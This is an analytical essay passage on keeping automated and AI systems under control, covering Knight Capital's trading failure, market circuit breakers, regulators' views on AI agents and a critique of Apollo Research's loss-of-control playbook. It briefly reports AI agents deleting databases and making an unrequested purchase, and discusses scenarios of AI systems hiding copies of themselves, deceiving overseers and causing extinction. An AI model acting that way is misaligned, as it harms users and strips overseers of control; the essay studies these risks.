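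Waymo objects that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents and claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure holds on freeways, the ban could put some passengers at greater risk by sending them to human-driven taxis. But an average over all Waymo's driving is weak evidence of the danger to road workers, who never agreed to take part. The DMV also let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets, so the ban's drawbacks are fairly small.

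The ban came six days after the construction-zone incident, and the suspension came about three weeks after the Cruise crash. A regulator that takes days or weeks to act is too slow to stop an accident in progress, but it can prevent the next one if it knows who should receive the order, what has gone wrong and how people will travel in the meantime.

In California, Waymo owns the cars, controls their software and holds the permit, so one order to the company applies to the whole fleet. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in other states, where the state's DMV has no authority. A public MCP server is much harder to withdraw, because thousands of people may have copies that its developer can't reach.

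Mandatory reports give the DMV and NHTSA a record of failures across the fleet, although the Cruise case shows how heavily that record depends on companies being candid. Driverless cars also fail in public, where passers-by can film them. Video of the encounter on Interstate 280 spread widely online before the DMV announced its ban, so Waymo could hardly have concealed it. A software agent can delete a company's records without any member of the public seeing it happen.

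Californians can still travel without Waymo. In late 2025 the company reported more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, or roughly 33,000 a day. The pause in freeway rides makes some Waymo journeys longer and perhaps more expensive, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes, but passengers can also use buses, trains, taxis and their own cars.

The DMV could become less willing to suspend driverless cars even if its powers stayed the same. If taxi firms closed, cities cut bus routes and fewer people learned to drive, a suspension might keep nurses from reaching hospitals and patients from reaching appointments. The DMV would then have to weigh a fault in the cars against the harm of stopping them, and it might tolerate faults that would lead to a ban today.

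California could reduce that risk by limiting how much of a city's transport one operator provides, or by making sure that several operators use different software. If two companies used the same driving system, a fault in it could force the DMV to suspend both. The state would also have to act while other services still existed. The Los Angeles Times already calls Waymo the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis, and a new operator has to complete two stages of testing before it can replace a suspended one.

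## Automated trading: limits set in advance

A faulty share-trading program can lose a fortune in six minutes, far less time than the six days California's DMV took to ban Waymo from freeways. Brokers and exchanges therefore rely on numerical limits that people set in advance, when they have time to think, and that take effect automatically. A broker's computer rejects orders that would take the firm past its limit, and exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount.

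The programs in the historical cases below followed rules written by programmers, and none was an AI agent. The cases are still relevant because limits set in advance respond to orders, positions and prices, so they work the same way whatever kind of program is trading.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when a technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

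The servers ran a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It also reused a yes-or-no marker on each order, called a flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted filled shares to another part of the program, and didn't test Power Peg again. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept trading on orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

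Knight's systems had produced warnings well before that. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, they sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened. The shares were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, so users had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held shares from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

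Staff then searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to an earlier version is a normal response to a bad update, but here the earlier version contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the fault spread to those servers too.

### Where Knight lost the time

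Of the three stages in the timing condition (detection, decision and stopping), Knight had unusually good conditions for detection, but lost the advantage twice.

| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | Emails reported the error and nobody acted | 89 minutes |
| Detection after the opening | Senior staff saw large positions | Very short |
| Decision and stopping | Staff looked for the cause, and one attempted fix spread the fault | Most of 45 minutes |

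Staff could have disconnected the router before finding the cause. Disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers, which may explain why they hesitated. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

There was also no single deadline for stopping the harm, because each trade added to it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so if it could have absorbed a loss of $50 million, it had roughly five minutes to act. An automatic limit could have worked much faster. Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, so at a steady rate they grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. Even a limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If Knight had lost the same proportion on those positions, it would have lost about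 $7 million.

Knight had received an earlier warning about its controls in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could also send bad orders. In its compliance reviews, it mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and missed that the router had none.

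### Limits on each broker's orders

Knight was already legally required to have automatic limits. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct market access. As published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also catch apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an abnormal price or size. According to the SEC, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster.

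Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their software.

The rule lets each firm choose its own limit, because one suited to a large bank would be useless at a small broker. SEC staff expect the firm to be able to explain its choice, according to the National Law Review. A limit that is too low blocks ordinary business on a busy day, while one that is too high stops a faulty program only after serious losses.

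A firm can also weaken a sensible limit by changing it. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that raised thresholds during the day without proper approval, or had no reliable way to restore them afterwards. A temporary increase for one large customer might still be in place when a program fails a month later.

### Halts for the whole market

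US exchanges halt all share trading if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous closing value. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 per cent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

Regulators and exchanges reached these numbers through experience. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by exchanges and trading firms, gives the history. The early rules used the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies.

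| Year | Falls that triggered a halt | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19% | A one-day fall of 22.6% in October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points, then equal to 5.4% and 8.5% | The index had risen, so the old figures represented much smaller falls |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | A fall of about 4.5% had halted trading in October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20%, measured on the S&P 500 | A fall of about 9% in May 2010 had triggered no halt |

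The thresholds set in points became stricter as share prices rose, without anyone deciding that they should. By October 1997, 350 points was a fall of only 4.54 per cent, which the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Percentage thresholds solved that problem, but in May 2010 the 10 per cent threshold was too high for a sudden crash. It also didn't apply after 2:30 p.m., and the worst of the crash came between 2:32 and 2:45.

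The current thresholds went unused until March 2020, when fears about COVID-19 led to four halts in eight trading days. On 16 March the index reached the 7 per cent limit one second after the opening. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, but at CME, a futures exchange, staff had to start the halt by hand after hearing about it on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts.

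### Selling before a halt

The prospect of a halt can also give investors a reason to sell. Someone who needs cash today might sell when the market is down 6 per cent, in case trading halts at 7. If enough people do the same, their selling causes the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled a market in which investors know that trading may be halted. As prices approach the threshold for a halt, trading increases and prices swing more sharply, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's empirical analysis supported these predictions. By contrast, *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed and became less aggressive near the threshold.

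Researchers also disagree about March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the limit. The WFE, an industry body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, but its members run the halts and have an interest in defending them.

The MWCB Working Group argued that the thresholds hadn't attracted prices. It pointed out that the index fell further after each halt, to between 8 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close, but never reached the next threshold at 13 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns how people trade before a halt. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell to develop.

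China's experience suggests that the spacing of thresholds matters. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from trading until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. The authorities dropped the system within a week.

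The American thresholds are further apart, and a 15-minute pause is a much smaller threat to someone who needs to sell than a closure until morning. Any magnet effect would probably be strongest near 20 per cent, but the market has never reached that threshold. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts that triggering halts when prices become too volatile, instead of when they reach a fixed level, would reduce the effect.

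### Price bands for single shares

One share can crash while the rest of the market is calm. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced bands that move with each share's recent price and block trades outside them. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a 15-second countdown starts if the best price that any seller will accept falls to the lower edge of the band, or the best price that any buyer will pay rises to the upper edge. If nobody fills or cancels the orders at that price before the countdown ends, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

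Suppose a share has a reference price of $100 and a band of 5 per cent on either side. A faulty program can't push the price to $60 in one second, because no trade can happen below $95. The 15 seconds give other traders a chance to buy if the fall was caused only by a brief shortage of buyers.

Price limits were a poor defence against errors like Knight's. Its router was buying some shares and selling others, so its orders were unlikely to make the whole market fall by 7 per cent. Prices moved by more than 10 per cent in 37 of the 154 stocks, and price bands could have interrupted trading in those. But a firm can lose a lot of money inside a price band if it buys enough shares. Only a limit on Knight's own orders or positions would have addressed that risk directly.

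The bands also have to apply whenever automated systems can trade. In 2026 exchanges proposed temporary bands for overnight trading, and the SEC invited comments on the plan. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) gives the proposed hours as 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Automatic limits matter more at night because fewer people are trading or watching the market.

### Cancelling trades

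Exchanges can sometimes undo a trade by cancelling it, which returns the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer. After the crash of 6 May 2010, in which some shares sold for as little as one cent, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the worst of the crash. For a share that had been worth $40, the cut-off was $16, so someone who sold at $17 had to bear the loss.

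The exchanges picked the 60 per cent figure after the crash, when traders already knew who would gain from it. They later set clearer thresholds in advance. When Knight's router failed in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 per cent. Most of Knight's trades were at prices much closer to normal, so they stood, and Knight had to close the positions at a loss.

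In both cases the exchanges had records of who had traded what, so they could have cancelled more trades. They were limited mainly by their own rules, which protect the people on the other side of the trade. Suppose a dealer bought shares for $20 and sold them to Knight at $21. If the exchange cancelled the sale after the price had fallen to $18, the dealer would get the shares back and lose $2 on each instead of making $1. Easy cancellation would also give brokers less reason to test their software.

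Exchanges can differ on whether to cancel trades after the same event. In March 2020, options exchanges run by Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the market-wide halts had begun, while CME cancelled none of the contracts that changed hands before its own staff stopped trading. The designer of an automated system therefore can't tell from the technology alone whether a trade is reversible, because that depends on the exchange's rules, the price and how quickly someone asks for a cancellation.

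### What financial authorities say about AI agents

Rule 15c3-5 applies to a broker's orders whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent produces them. But an agent could spread its orders across several brokers, each of which would check only the orders it received. It might also learn to sell just before a halt. Payments have their own rules, which usually assume that a person has agreed to each transaction.

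Authorities initially relied on existing rules. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu, chief data officer at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), named speed as a main source of new risk, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She said the FCA would use its current rules to hold senior managers responsible. Payment Expert (2026) reported that by March 2026 the FCA was considering whether payment rules needed to change. Open questions included what counts as a customer's consent and who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

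The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a possible way for customers to consent to payments made by an AI agent. The customer gives the agent a budget, such as £100, and the system checks each payment against what the customer authorised. Like a broker's pre-trade limit, this caps how much the agent can lose, but a £90 payment to a fraudster would still be within budget.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed non-binding practices for firms, including human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. A threshold for single transactions would miss an error like Knight's, where the damage came from a huge number of small orders. If a person had to approve payments above £1,000, an agent could still make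 500 payments of £900 and spend £450,000 without approval. A firm would also need a limit on the total, as Rule 15c3-5 requires for brokers.

Later that month Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026) reported that the Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

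Breeden was concerned that many agents in markets might respond to the same event in the same way, as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported. Each agent could stay within its own limit while their combined selling caused a crash. The Bank had said in April that it was testing for such herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

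A market-wide halt based on prices would stop a crash like this without anyone having to identify its cause. A kill switch for only the faulty AI models would be less disruptive, but someone would have to work out which orders came from them. Knight couldn't do that quickly even within its own firm. Regulators could make it easier by requiring firms to label orders from AI agents. Even then, stopping all the agents could make a crash worse if they included many of the remaining buyers.

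The FCA published guidance on 24 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the regulator tells firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. It also expects them to understand the controls needed "in real time and in stress situations". Firms remain responsible even when another company supplies the agent. The FCA lets firms choose the limits, as the SEC does with brokers.

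### Cryptocurrency transfers

These safeguards depend on a broker, bank or exchange that can refuse a transaction or help reverse it. An agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can send money without any of them. The network checks that the key is valid and the wallet has enough money, but not that the owner wanted the payment. Once the network confirms a transfer, the sender usually cannot recall it. The network also runs overnight and at weekends, with no market-wide halt.

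This gap matters more as developers build payment tools for agents, including the growing number of cryptocurrency tools that Stein found in the UK monitoring trial. New UK legislation regulates cryptoassets, but the law firm Linklaters noted in 2026 that it didn't yet provide for the use of stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value) in regulated payment services.

Card companies have started to offer a remedy for agents' mistakes. In April 2026 American Express launched a scheme that includes purchase protection for agents' transactions, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. A month earlier, World and Coinbase launched AgentKit, which links an agent to a verified person. Identifying that person may help a victim find someone to sue, but doesn't in itself recover the money.

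Even on a cryptocurrency network, people can occasionally reverse a transfer, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. In 2016, after a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, most users of the Ethereum network agreed to change its software and return the money. Others refused and kept using the original version, which still exists as a separate currency. An ordinary user whose agent sends £5,000 to the wrong address can't expect other users to change the software to recover it.

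The owner can set limits before the agent pays. One option is to give the agent a separate wallet containing only £100 and keep the key to the main wallet somewhere it can't reach. Some wallets can also enforce a daily maximum or require a second key for large transfers. Without such limits, an agent with the only key to a full wallet could empty it with one mistaken transfer.

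## Measuring loss of control by severity and persistence

Brokers can set limits in advance because trading losses are easy to count in dollars. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues tried to put loss of control on a dollar scale too. The report is the most explicit attempt so far to grade how serious a loss of control would be. Its two criteria are severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has started.

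### Three degrees

| Degree | Description | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | An agent buys something without permission |
| Bounded | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the two boundaries | AI systems cause months of blackouts |
| Strict | Maximum harm, permanent | Around $550 trillion | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control. Their examples of deviations include Replit's database deletion and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In both cases people failed to "reliably direct" an AI system, so the EU code's definition, read alone, could cover them. But the code only regulates risks that have a significant impact on the EU market, and the loss of one database doesn't have that impact.

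Their other reason for leaving out deviations is weaker. None of the scenarios they costed fell below $1.4 billion, so they infer that researchers use "loss of control" only for larger events. But people who write about AI disasters tend to choose large ones, so the absence of small ones is weak evidence of where the concept ends.

The three degrees are still useful for policy. Apollo Research argues that each needs different legal duties, and that confusing them leads governments to overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious crises. For example, an unwanted purchase can be handled by refunding it and narrowing the AI system's permissions, while a blackout across a continent requires emergency powers.

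### From 130 works to 12 costed scenarios

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments for passages that explained in detail, as a story or an argument, how an AI system would cause a particular outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these, from eight works, had an outcome specific enough to estimate its cost.

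They then converted each cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The lower boundary of $1.4 billion scores 62, because its base-10 logarithm is about 9.15 and that of $550 trillion is about 14.74. Every tenfold increase in loss adds about 6.8 points. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would score 59, just below the boundary.

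| Scenario | Basis for the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals money to bribe people | "Billions of dollars" in the original text | $3 billion | 64 |
| Email assistant makes Americans more anxious | One year of extra medical costs | $6.32 billion | 66 |
| Blackouts in the US and EU | 5–15% of demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Conflict between the US and China | Disrupted trade in a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
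| Security AI paralyses US infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with AI help | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Shutting down an automated economy | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| AI releases a highly lethal virus | 25–35% of people die, at $50,000 per life | $120 trillion | 96 |
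| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of two estimates, one of them total world wealth | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

A logarithmic scale suits such rough estimates. The estimated cost of the infrastructure scenario ranges from $1.28 trillion, if the damage resembled Hurricane Sandy's, to $25.4 trillion, if it resembled Hurricane Maria's in Puerto Rico. This twentyfold difference is only nine points on the scale, and the scenario counts as bounded either way.

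The same compression hides very important differences. A virus that killed about 2.4 billion people would score only four points less than extinction, a smaller difference in score than the one between a $1 billion loss and a $10 billion loss.

The lower boundary also depends on a choice between two thresholds in a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security. The department counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, but set the threshold at $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues used the higher figure, adjusted for inflation. The same adjustment would raise the lower figure to about $140 million, or a score of 55, and Knight's loss would then exceed the boundary. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would be a deviation under the higher threshold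 but a national-level event under the lower one.

The scale handles deaths badly because the result depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. At $50,000 per life, an accident that killed 27,000 people and did no other damage would cost $1.35 billion and count as a deviation. US government agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million, and at that value 140 deaths would reach the upper boundary for a deviation. Stix and colleagues surely don't intend 27,000 deaths to count as a deviation, and they describe the boundaries as aids to intuition. But a regulator that adopted the scale would need a separate limit for deaths, like the one in California's SB 53.

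### One estimate on two axes

Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence. They used the same dollar estimate for both scores because the original texts contain little about how long each harm would take to stop. As a result, all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line. The graph can't show whether severe events are also hard to stop, because they assumed this when they scored the scenarios.

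Stix and colleagues justify this by pointing out that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more. This is true, but a total cost doesn't show how long the harm lasted. A $10 billion loss could come from one day or from 1,000 days at $10 million each. They acknowledge that the two criteria may diverge in other scenarios, and suggest researching this.

Using separate axes for severity and persistence can easily mislead readers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes the bounded degree of loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, a combination that could never appear on the original graph.

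Some of the estimates leave out duration. In the scenario about shutting down an automated economy, the disruption lasts for decades, but the estimated loss of $16.7 trillion is 15 per cent of one year's world output. Stix and colleagues call this figure extremely conservative. If the world lost that much every year for 20 years, the total would be $334 trillion and the score would rise from 90 to 98.5, close to the score for extinction. The estimate for the anxiety scenario also covers only one year, although people take years to notice the harm.

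Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, does not include whether people can repair the damage. They compare interrupting a loss of control to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. The deletion at PocketOS was over in nine seconds, which left nothing to interrupt, so its persistence would have been close to zero even if every backup had been lost for good.

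The method also excludes gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over their own future, because it is too uncertain to put a cost on. Yet two of the four extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith. Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. He argues that extinction is its most likely form, and this is the only form whose cost Stix and colleagues estimated.

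AI systems might instead run the economy while people live comfortably but nobody can change the systems or shut them down. World output might even rise, in which case there would be no loss for the formula to convert. This world would still be past the point of no return. Gruetzemacher notes that people might permanently lose control without going extinct, and that such outcomes would vary in severity. The survey by Barrett and colleagues includes the view that losing control is a harm in itself.

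### Measuring persistence separately

Later papers separate severity from persistence more clearly. Gruetzemacher grades the difficulty of regaining control separately from the severity of the incident. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, keeps the three degrees but treats time as a separate dimension.

A separate measure of persistence would need to include at least the time and resources needed to regain control. The time would run from when people could no longer reliably direct or stop the system until they could do so again and had checked that no copies were still running. The measure would also count any harm done by the recovery itself, such as harm from a deliberate power cut, but not the damage the AI system had already caused.

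An average time to regain control is meaningless if people might never regain it, so the measure would also need the probability that they never do. For example, an estimate might give a 90 per cent chance of regaining control within a month and a 10 per cent chance of never regaining it. Three invented cases show how far this measure can differ from the dollar score.

| Case | Damage | Dollar score | Time to regain control | Cost of regaining control |
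|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trading program fails until an automatic halt | $5 billion | 66 | Ten minutes | Almost none |
| An AI system hides copies of itself on scattered devices | $10 million | 47 | Years, possibly never | Replacing every device it may have reached |
| AI systems run a prosperous economy that nobody can redirect | None | No score | Never | No price would be enough |

The trading failure has the highest score but is the easiest to end. A government trying to avoid a point of no return would prepare for the cases in the wrong order if it ranked them by their cost in dollars.

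Companies could measure part of this in drills by timing how long it takes to revoke an agent's credentials, rebuild its systems on clean machines and get the service running without it. For much more capable future AI systems, they would have to rely on expert judgement, which could be badly wrong.

It may also be hard to tell when to start measuring how long a loss of control has lasted. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify when it happened and the damage appears only later. Chin and colleagues understand control as people's ability to set and reach their own goals. A measure based on that ability might detect such a change before it caused any financial loss.

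### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

The playbook's practical advice doesn't depend on the scores. Stix and colleagues recommend examining each AI system's affordances, permissions and deployment context (what it is for and where it works). An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army has a very different context from one that helps the same army select targets.

They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and spread through connected systems before anyone could respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They recommend extra care in these contexts and outright refusal in a few, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

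To show how the advice works, they describe an assistant that summarises and answers a person's email. The proposed design lets it use the internet, read the calendar, open the user's files, and read, send and delete messages. Their review leads to several changes:

- The assistant loses internet access, because the user can supply any information it needs.
- It can archive messages but not delete them, so a mistake is recoverable.
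- It can open only one folder, to which only the user can add files.
- The calendar shows when the user is busy, without the details of appointments.
- It may see only the current email thread, if the user accepts a less helpful assistant.

The user should review these choices regularly, and whenever a more capable model replaces the old one or the inbox starts to receive more confidential mail.

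The example doesn't cover prompt injection, but the narrower access would also help against it, because a hijacked assistant that sees only one thread can't forward the rest of the inbox. Stix and colleagues also suggest having the user approve each outgoing message, but this brings back approval fatigue.

They expect such restrictions to become harder to maintain, because every restriction makes an AI system less useful, and this loss of usefulness grows as the system becomes more capable.

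### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability and access to cause a bounded or strict loss of control if something went wrong. They compare this state, which can exist before anything has gone wrong, to sitting on a powder keg.

The argument has four steps:

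1. AI systems will continue to become more capable, including in ways that make loss of control more likely.
2. Companies and governments will have growing economic and strategic reasons to give these systems more access and use them in high-stakes contexts.
3. Some system will therefore eventually have, or be able to get, enough access to cause a loss of control.
4. From then on, people avoid a loss of control only if the system never malfunctions in the wrong way, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

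Society could reach this state in two ways. People might grant the access themselves because they misjudge the risk, accept it for the benefits, or fear falling behind a competitor. Or an AI system might exploit weaknesses to gain access that nobody meant to give it.

The first route does not require the AI system to behave unusually, and earlier cases show it on a small scale. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with almost no permission checks, and PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it. Neither case was anywhere near a bounded loss of control, but in both, people had widened the access for convenience or by mistake.

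Evidence for the second route is thinner. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 studies of eight relevant properties. It rated the evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and survive independently as "speculative", because the only two studies had conflicting results. It found more support for strategic deception, from seven assessments, but mostly in artificial settings. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They cover only systems available up to mid-2025, so they may understate what current systems can do.

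In the fourth step, malfunction includes both misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people didn't intend, and "pure malfunction", which is an ordinary fault. For example, some early language models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Stix and colleagues argue that faults like this would remain possible even if researchers solved misalignment.

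No complex system is free of faults, but most faults are harmless. Giving a wrong definition doesn't put an AI system in control of a power grid, and a system that crashes usually stops acting. To cause a loss of control, a pure malfunction would have to produce harmful actions that continued while people tried to stop them. This is possible, but much less likely than malfunctions in general.

Stix and colleagues also describe every change in an AI system or its access as another roll of the dice. Repeated risks add up, but the total depends on whether they shrink. With a constant 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, the total reaches about 40 per cent after 50 years and eventually approaches certainty. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. The argument therefore shows that society can't rule out a loss of control, but not that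 one is probable. Showing that it is probable would require evidence that safety won't improve fast enough.

Stix and colleagues recommend delaying the state of vulnerability for as long as possible and, if society reaches it, continually preventing malfunctions from turning into a loss of control. They don't claim that disaster is inevitable.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because it takes time to invent methods, build useful products and get people to adopt them. They think people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that controlling AI will be a growing part of many jobs.

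This challenges the second step of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor contend that AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators hold it back. If they are right, competition won't push AI systems into power stations and armies as soon as the systems are capable enough. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track". He recommends making society more resilient and encouraging wider use of AI.

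Their essay was among the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed, but it supplied none of the 12 scenarios. Stix and colleagues were looking for detailed accounts of disaster, so an argument that people will prevent one could not count in their results. The 12 scenarios therefore show what researchers worry about but not how likely it is, which Stix and colleagues don't estimate.

According to oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In the same reply, oliviahelens objects that gradual effects don't prove AI resembles earlier technologies, because the effects might be gradual only at first.

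AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through control without solving misalignment. Members of the group had written *AI 2027*, one of the playbook's four extinction scenarios, in which AI systems automate AI research and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explained why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find.

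Two months later the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed about whether AI would radically transform the world within a decade, but Kapoor and his co-authors agreed that misalignment remains unsolved and that AI shouldn't autonomously control critical systems. Both sides could therefore accept much of the playbook's modest advice on access. Removing an email assistant's ability to delete messages, for instance, is sensible whether superintelligence is five years away or impossible.

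The cases so far give each side some support. Driverless cars need permits and years of testing, and the authorities that advise power and water companies want AI kept within narrow limits. Coding agents have spread much faster, and their users have often removed the safeguards. Slow adoption in dangerous industries is less reassuring if access can spread by accident. A waterworks might never decide to let an AI system run its pumps, but an agent in its office could still find an engineer's password.

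Stix and colleagues say that society will "eventually" reach a state of vulnerability but give no date, so slow adoption wouldn't refute them. It would give engineers and regulators more time to reduce the yearly risk, but that time helps only if people can still withdraw an AI system's access. Withdrawing access becomes harder once people can no longer do the work without the system.

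## Gradual dependence on AI and the loss of the ability to take over

A factory that has scrapped its old controller may have an off switch for its AI system that it can't use without serious disruption. A company can end up in the same position even if all its AI systems do exactly what it wants. Each decision to automate a task, or not to replace someone who retires, makes sense at the time, so an investigator would struggle to find a mistake.

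Some researchers think whole societies could gradually lose the ability to take over from AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which minor disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a version that doesn't need a critical event, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government until they can't win it back.

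### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that these three systems currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because the systems can't function without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whoever wins the election. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment and suspect that it matters more than deliberate influence. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

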